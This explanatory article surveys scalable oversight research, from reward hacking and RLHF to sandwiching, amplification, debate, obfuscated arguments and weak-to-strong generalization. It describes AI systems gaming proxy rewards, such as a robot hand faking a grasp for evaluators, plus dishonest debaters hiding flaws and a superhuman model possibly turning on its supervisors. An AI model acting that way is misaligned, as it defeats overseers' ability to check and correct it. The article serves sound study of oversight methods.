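# Scalable oversight: supervising AI on tasks people cannot easily evaluate

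## The problem named in 2016 and what it has come to mean

Scalable oversight is the problem of training and checking AI systems when good human evaluation is too expensive to provide often, or when people cannot provide it at all without help. Most methods for shaping an AI system's behaviour depend at some point on a person judging whether the system did well. But a system may produce far more work than anyone can read, and some of it may be too hard for people to judge. Some researchers expect AI to help people judge the work of other AI. Others expect strong models to learn well even from weak supervision, and sceptics doubt that either approach will still work for systems much smarter than people.

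Amodei, Olah and colleagues named scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). It was one of five causes of accidents in machine learning that they described, aiming for ones researchers could start experimenting on immediately. The problem arises when a designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but evaluating it often is impractical.

### The cleaning robot

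Amodei and colleagues' running example is a robot that cleans an office and learns by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a system called an agent attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt is an episode. The agent receives a number, the reward, for how well it did, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. What the agent learns therefore depends on how the reward is calculated. For the office robot, they suggested basing it on how happy the user would be with the result after a few hours spent looking at it in detail. This is the true objective, meaning what people would reward if they could examine the work thoroughly.

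That test takes too long to run on every episode. Suppose training takes 10,000 episodes and a proper inspection takes two hours. Inspecting every episode would take 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person. Inspecting 1% of them would take 200 hours, or five weeks, which is feasible but leaves 9,900 episodes without a reward.

Training therefore needs a quicker check, such as using a camera to detect visible dirt on the floor. That check is a proxy, a signal that stands in for the true objective but can differ from it. Suppose the robot sweeps the dirt under the rug. It leaves no visible dirt, so it gets full reward, and it probably finishes sooner than a robot that carries the dirt out. The learning algorithm strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so over thousands of episodes it strengthens this one. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well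 on the training signal without doing what the designers meant to reward. A two-hour inspection would catch it because the inspector would look under the rug.

Amodei and colleagues traced some reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A cleaning robot's use of bleach may track how much cleaning it does, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bottle down the drain. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as what occurs when training shifts a system towards work that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They suggest that this happens because a proxy compresses many qualities into one score, so very different behaviour can earn the same mark. For example, a robot scored on how much dirt a camera sees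 can earn the same reward for sweeping dirt under a rug as for removing it.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Amodei and colleagues proposed a way to spend the 200 hours, which they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only in that the agent sees its reward in just a few of the 10,000 episodes, though its performance in all of them counts. In the simpler version, those few are picked at random. In the version they found most interesting, the agent can request the reward (a label) for the episodes it would learn most from, but it has to limit its requests.

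The agent can learn from the labeled episodes alone, but only slowly. To do better, it must also use the 9,900 without labels, and much of the task is learning which proxies predict the reward, and under what conditions. The robot might begin with detailed human evaluations, then learn that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with them, and later that a check for visible dirt takes less effort and still helps. If the robot hides a mess, the check and the evaluation no longer agree, because the floor looks clean while the inspected reward is low. Amodei and colleagues argued that an agent that relies on easily obtained signals to estimate its reward therefore has an incentive to keep those signals accurate.

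If the robot hid dirt in one episode out of twenty, an inspector who checked 100 random episodes would have about a 0.6% chance of missing every instance. If it hid dirt in one episode out of two hundred, that chance would be about 60%. The argument also depends on the inspector looking under the rug.

Amodei and colleagues listed four ways to build such an agent. In supervised reward learning, a model learns to predict reward from the labelled episodes and estimates it for the rest, with less weight given to less certain estimates. Semi-supervised or active reward learning also gives the agent some choice over the labels, so it might identify notable events and request their rewards. Unsupervised value iteration uses the unlabelled episodes to improve the agent's estimates of how much future reward each situation leads to, since even these episodes show which situations follow which. For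 agents that plan with a model of their environment, unsupervised model learning uses the unlabelled episodes to improve that model.

They also proposed a first experiment to test whether an agent shown its reward on a random 10% of episodes could learn a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, nearly as fast as one shown its reward on every episode. They thought success quite likely. Next would come Atari games, where an agent might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen requests to see its reward, and then perhaps real robots, with a person supplying the rewards.

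"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives less space to two other approaches. Distant supervision replaces evaluations of individual decisions with rough hints, or with information about the decisions as a whole, such as that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent assigns subtasks to lower-level agents and rewards them itself, so people need to judge only the top-level agent's few, large decisions.

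### Reward models and human feedback

Supervised reward learning became the popular variant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents that had no access to the real reward. The agent starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which looks better. A neural network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to predict what people would prefer. The agent trains on the predicted rewards, its new behaviour provides more clips to compare, and the loop repeats. To choose the clips, Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of the reward model and showed people the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. This was a rough way to find the most useful comparisons, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

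The reward model adds up its predicted reward over each of the two clips to get totals R₁ and R₂. It then predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Equal totals give 50%, and a one-point lead for the first clip gives about 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the game's own reward in the driving game Enduro, but on Qbert the agent failed to learn to beat the first level. The method also worked for goals that are easy to recognise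 but hard to write down. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. These took under an hour of a person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labels for an Atari game cost about $36, at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25, so a year after the 2016 paper, human feedback on tasks like these no longer cost much more than computing.

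The reward model is still a proxy, though, and training can exploit it. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. Stiennon and colleagues found this problem in language models trained to summarise text (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, according to human raters. With heavier training the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

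This method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers for the model to imitate and then rank answers the model produced. They trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The contractors preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

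### From costly judgment to judgment out of reach

Making labels easier to collect doesn't help if the evaluators judge wrongly. In an early case from OpenAI's 2017 post, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A careful inspection would find dirt hidden under a rug, but here the robot hand fooled the people inspecting its work. Showing them more clips from the same angle would presumably have led to more of the same mistakes. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let evaluators judge depth.

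Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) addressed that difficulty in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They wrote that human judgment fails as a training signal when a task is "too complicated for a human to directly evaluate". They proposed iterated amplification, which, like recursive reward modelling and debate, uses AI to help the judge. By 2022, scalable oversight was defined by this difficulty. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising AI that may be better than people at "most skills relevant to the task at hand".

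This is a harder problem than the one in the office. There, a correct verdict existed and had a price of two hours, and the work lay in stretching a few correct verdicts over many episodes. Under the 2022 definition a person may inspect for two hours, or two hundred, and still get it wrong. Semi-supervised learning has no obvious remedy for that, because an agent that learns efficiently from a few labels can learn their systematic errors just as efficiently. (Whether a strong model can nonetheless do better than the labels it learns from is the question of weak-to-strong generalization.)

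Researchers now use the term in both senses, sometimes with the same citation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the 2016 paper for the problem of supervising systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, credits the same literature with the idea of supervision as a costly resource with a budget. The older sense may prove more urgent. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers also increasingly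 use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and people may struggle to verify that oversight.

### Sandwiching

The 2022 definition makes research difficult, because if nobody can judge the work, nobody can tell whether a method of oversight succeeded. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had proposed a way around this in a 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers would choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the two groups'. For instance, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people fluent in only English or only French might supervise translation between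 the two. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the experts take no part until the end, when they evaluate the result.

Bowman and colleagues then ran a simplified trial. Participants could talk to a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters but not retrain it, and answer keys took the place of experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question so that nobody could read the whole story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

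| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with assistant, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone and higher than they did without it, largely because they questioned it closely. On the exam questions, they asked about each answer option separately and reset the conversation in between. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up in the text. They came to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic. Models have since become far better at exam questions like these, so the scores now matter mainly because they come from the first trial of the design.

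The trial was small, and some choices made it easier than the real problem. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each task because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, too high to represent non-experts. Dropping them left four people per task and made it harder to see cases where the assistant didn't help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which nobody supervising a system beyond their own ability could do. However, their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

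The results on confidence are more worrying. On MMLU, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, turning slight underconfidence into overconfidence. The group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but was right on only 81% of them. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims in subjects they knew too little about to check. Anthropic had trained this assistant to be helpful, and it had no incentive to argue for the wrong answer.

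## The view that AI can help people judge

Assisted judging is any method in which AI helps a person or a weaker model evaluate another AI's work. Its supporters assume that checking work is usually easier than producing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly made this assumption about many of the tasks people want AI to do. For instance, far more people can review a research paper competently than could have written it. If the assumption holds, people can train AI to do things they cannot do themselves.

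AI help should make checking easier. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. A person reading it will miss bugs. But if a second model points to a line and gives an input on which that line fails, the person only has to confirm the bug.

Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Judging a bare yes-or-no answer can take as much work as finding it, though Leike and colleagues thought that asking for an explanation as well would usually give the judge something easier to check. As another exception, Leike wrote that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

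### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers a question by asking the current model a series of subquestions and combining its answers. Training then adjusts the model to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that are easy enough to do alone. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for the model, which learns the new answers in turn. According to Christiano and colleagues, if all goes well, the model eventually approximates the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of the person. It answers directly and need not follow the steps the team would have taken. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions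 and combines answers, and it generates the training data.

The only standard for a good answer is how the person puts the pieces together, and nobody ever checks the answers against the truth.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model saw a table that sent each of 64 numbers to another, and had to work out where a number would end up after as many as 64 moves. A natural way to split this task is to find where 32 moves lead, then where 32 more lead from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, so the results show that the training loop can work, but not whether people can split real tasks.

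### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues kept the reward model of ordinary human feedback and added help for the people who give it. People first train an agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent helps them judge the work of a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every novel would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, so people can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

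The assistants have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot comes from another book, the author agent can copy one without penalty. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. They left open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger ones in the next.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built a version of this at OpenAI with GPT-3. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at each level. At the higher levels they read only the summaries that the model was condensing. Each piece of feedback would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had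 read whole books.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which it had seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its summaries often read like lists of events and were, on average, clearly worse than the human ones.

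Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because errors carried over from lower levels to higher ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A person judging the next level up would see the proposal in the text being summarized and have no reason to mark it wrong. Anyone can trace such a claim back to the original passage, but they would have to suspect it first.

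A more capable assistant could cause worse problems. Beyond the first level, assistants do work that people cannot check unaided, and Leike called knowing when to trust them a core open problem. He worried that a system might recognise that a task was too hard for its current judges and conclude that it was free to do anything.

### Debate

In debate, an opponent has the job of finding faults. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. Once trained, a system can answer questions without holding a debate.

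Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about the passport, but Alice had a reason to mention it because it counted against Bob's answer. Irving and colleagues based debate on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that only experiments could show where this is true.

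Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network they had trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, picked at random. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing a pixel to show the judge. In the main version, the liar had to name a digit at the start, and the judge chose between the two named digits. The liar won if any of the nine possible lies worked.

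| Judge correct (%) | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| Debate, liar names no digit in advance | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| Debate, liar names a digit at the start | 85.2 | 88.9 |

Debate helped much more when the liar had to commit to one answer. When the liar still won, it was often by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have had a line.

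This setting was easier than a debate in words because neither player could misreport a pixel, and both could test thousands of continuations on the judge before each move. Researchers have since tested debate with language models and human judges.

### How one path can stand for a whole tree

Suppose a claim depends on two subclaims, each of those depends on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 claims. A person checking one a minute would need about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work, to check them all.

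A debate follows one path of 20 steps. If Alice's main claim is false, at least one of the two subclaims under it must be false, and Bob picks a false one. He does this at every level until Alice is defending a single false claim that the judge can check. If her main claim is true and she has argued honestly, every claim below it is also true, so Bob cannot win whichever path he takes.

Irving and colleagues illustrated this with counting prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. Bob asks for her count in each half of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, but hers must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat this until, after 20 splits, they are arguing over whether one number is prime. The judge has to do 20 additions and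 test that number.

To find the limits of the method, Irving and colleagues turned to complexity theory, which groups problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Three classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.
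- NP contains those where every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.
- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is this kind of task, since a computer can go through the numbers one by one and store only a running total.

Now let a polynomial-time algorithm H play the judge. If H answers a question q alone, it can handle problems in P. If an AI system supplies a proof x for H to check, the two can handle NP, because the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) accept. Adding an opponent makes the test stricter: there must be an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

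∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Computer scientists already knew that formulas like this, with a polynomial number of turns, can express every problem in PSPACE. Optimal debate with a polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE.

The theorem places no limit on the debaters' computing power, and it holds only if they always find the best move and the judge applies H without error. People may make errors, and Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might stick to what they already believe, whatever the debaters say. The researchers presented the theorem as an analogy and thought only experiments could show whether people judge well enough.

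### Tasks that may not split

All three methods depend on breaking a large task into parts that someone can judge separately, which researchers call factorization. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that this works in general, though he accepts that some problems split well, as production lines show. He argues that a general method of supervising AI would have to split almost every problem, then split every part again, and a single part that people cannot break down could ruin the result. A group can always match its best member by letting that person do all the work, but these methods rule that out because they require everyone's share to be small. He also expects that in a large tree of helpers, people would pass the most persuasive answers up the tree whether or not they were right, even if every helper meant well.

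The book summaries partly support this objection. Wu and colleagues noted that a detail early in a mystery may matter only at the end. Resentment between two characters may build through moments that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

One reply is that Wentworth relies heavily on experience with human organisations, whose members have competing interests and may distort information for their own benefit. Copies of one model might share a goal, and their labour would be cheap. Wentworth answers that even small start-ups of well-meaning people struggle to coordinate.

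Debate also requires less of the person than basic amplification, in which a person or a model imitating one has to think of useful subquestions. In debate an opponent looks for the weak point, so Irving and colleagues argued that the method can work even when no human could have thought of the right question. This answers only part of the objection, because the judge still has to decide the narrow point on which the debate ends, and there may be no such point when the evidence is spread thinly over a whole book.

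### Obfuscated arguments

In the 20-level debate, Bob had to pick the false half at every step, but he may not know which half is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions in which people played both the debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

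A simple case uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he cannot tell which without learning something about the factors. Whichever he picks, Alice splits that range again. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, since it looks so unlike an honest argument. They found the physics cases much harder to tell apart from honest arguments.

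They also described a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She shows that the subclaim would support her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

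If exactly one of the 1,048,576 claims at the bottom of the tree is false and Bob guesses at each branch, he will reach the false claim in about one debate in a million. In all the others, the judge will see Alice's last claim hold up. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments about the same physics questions were also long, and a dishonest critic can always insist that one of them contains a mistake somewhere.

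This weakens the 2018 theorem, which relied on debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano wrote that if debaters, like judges, are limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. They thought that in practice an argument would have to be short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few.

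Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out in full an argument that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be impossibly long even when the AI's own computation is short.

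### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the branching tree but gave Bob an easier job. A round goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
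4. She splits that subclaim, and the next round begins.

Alice gains points when Bob's estimates in the new round differ from his previous estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they differ in the other direction. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

Bob therefore doesn't need to find the flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. If a judge ruled on that subclaim immediately, she would gain 0.25 points three times out of four and lose 0.75 points the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Bob can keep saying that the main claim is false, and Alice cannot gain from hiding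 the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff for wrong answers close to zero and needs not much more computing power than she has. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem.) The extra computation depends heavily on the number of subclaims per round, q, because it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof doesn't provide a way to build Bob's strategy, because constructing it requires the true answers. Experiments would have to show whether training can find it.

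An honest Alice must also be able to win. For that, she must know the right answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, reversing that majority would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to make the conclusion unreliable.

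If Alice's only correct arguments are unstable, Bob can defeat her by slightly lowering each probability, and the judge will reject a true conclusion. Instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. Requiring stability may still exclude many arguments, including many mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. For such proofs, the researchers suggest having the debaters write in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

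Stability also affects how many debates training needs. A tree with four subclaims per step and ten levels has 1,048,576 claims at the bottom, so random guessing would find a single flaw about once in a million debates. Suppose instead that all four subclaims at each step are true, and that the conclusion would survive losing any one of them. Then ρ is 2, and about 2¹⁰ (roughly a thousand) debates should give a useful training signal. If all four have to hold, ρ is 4 and the number goes back up to about a million.

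The guarantee also depends on the human judging the last round correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem, along with the risk that debaters could hide information in the subclaims.

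## The view that strong models can outgrow weak supervisors

Assisted judging tries to improve the judge, while other researchers ask whether a strong model can learn the right thing even when the judge stays weak. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that it might, because a model pretrained on a vast amount of text may represent what people want before anyone trains it to act on it. If a model can write complicated code, for example, it probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only need to draw out what the model already knows.

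Suppose a supervisor marks 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 300 wrong. A model trained on those labels might learn to predict what the supervisor would say, including the mistakes. But if the model already separates true statements from false ones, it may more easily learn to say what is true, which fits 700 of the labels. It would then be more accurate than its supervisor. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

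Researchers disagree about whether weak-to-strong training is a form of scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues reserve that term for methods that improve human supervision, and call their own approach complementary. Leike, a co-author, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but that he expected to use both. For example, an AI assistant could help people compare answers, and a strong reward model could then learn from their imperfect comparisons. A researcher named Ansh argued in a post on the forum LessWrong that the two should be one research direction that tests methods from each against the other. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats weak-to-strong training as scalable oversight, which fits the broad 2022 definition of the term as supervising AI that may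 be better than people.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (fully supervised student − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels. The fully supervised student is the same model trained on correct labels instead, and its accuracy is the ceiling. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the fully supervised student 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR.

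A high PGR doesn't always mean the weak labels helped much. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a small model that averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice tests to supervise a much larger one. The larger model scored 79.4% before training on any labels, 86.0% after training on the small model's labels and 87.0% after training on correct ones. The PGR is 0.97, but it would have been 0.78 without that training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the larger model's starting score. By that measure, the weak labels produced 87% of the gain that correct labels did.

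### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. Where the gap between the two models was widest, a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, supervised GPT-4.

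"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested models on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, converted into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modelling, where the model had to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
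|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Further training on the text of the answers, without the ratings, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

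Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss is high when the student's answer differs from the label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a term that is lower when the student is more confident in its own answer, even if the label contradicts it. If the student is 90% sure that the answer is yes and the label is no, the usual loss pushes it towards no and the extra term pushes it towards yes. The extra term helped most when the student was far stronger than its supervisor. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, perhaps because their answers were less reliable.

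In chess, a larger student trained by the same supervisor recovered less of the gap. Burns and colleagues therefore had the weak model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised an even larger one. This improved the chess results but helped little on the language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

The reward modelling result matters most, because RLHF trains systems against reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, said that reward modelling was the task he really cared about and that the method had not worked as well as the team had hoped. Burns and colleagues didn't train anything against their reward models. Heavy training against a reward model can make the results worse, as the earlier work on summaries showed,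 so even a high PGR would not have settled whether the reward models were safe to train against.

Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had finished its first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

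### Why people may be a different kind of supervisor

Burns and colleagues wrote that small models may be a poor stand-in for people, partly because future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, since they learn from text that people wrote. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. A future student model might therefore easily learn to say what the person would say, and never show that it knows better.

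The other worry is that the pretraining text probably contained human answers to questions much like those in the tests, which may have made GPT-4's knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Nobody will have written down answers to questions that no human can answer, so a superhuman model's knowledge of them may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues checked this on a small scale with images. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from pictures without labels, and those models still did much better than AlexNet. This is some evidence against the second worry, but it doesn't address the first.

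Even if both worries are unfounded, people would have to use the method on tasks where they cannot check the result. Leike called this a "leap of faith on generalization" and wrote that he was not a fan of it. He thought a superhuman model would probably know when people were taking the leap, which would make that a natural moment for it to turn on them. He suggested also using weak-to-strong training as a second check on models trained in other ways.

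### When a student filters out errors

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when a student model trained to match its teacher's labels outperforms the teacher instead of just copying it. They used linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. The teacher estimates p weights from noisy examples, then labels m new inputs. The student fits those labels exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. It is no larger than the teacher and follows the same training rule.

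With 1,000 weights and at least 1,000 labels, the labels determine every weight, and the student becomes an exact copy. With 300 labels, many sets of weights would fit, and the student recovers only part of the teacher:

student's weights = P × teacher's weights

Here P is a projection, which keeps the part of the teacher's weights that lies in a 300-dimensional space and discards the rest. The space depends on the inputs the student happens to be trained on, but on average P keeps more of the directions in which inputs vary a lot. If the useful part of the teacher's weights lies mostly in those directions and much of the error lies elsewhere, P removes more of the error than of the useful part, and the student outperforms the teacher. If inputs vary equally in every direction, P shrinks both in the same proportion and the student cannot outperform the teacher.

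The student therefore needs an intermediate number of labels, because it learns too little from too few and copies the teacher's noise if it has too many. The right range depends on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, and is sometimes wide. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in language models, where adding more teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

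The errors in this regression come from random noise and limited data, but people also make systematic mistakes, which a student can learn. This is consistent with early tests by Burns and colleagues, in which students outperformed their supervisors by more when the supervisors' errors were harder to imitate.

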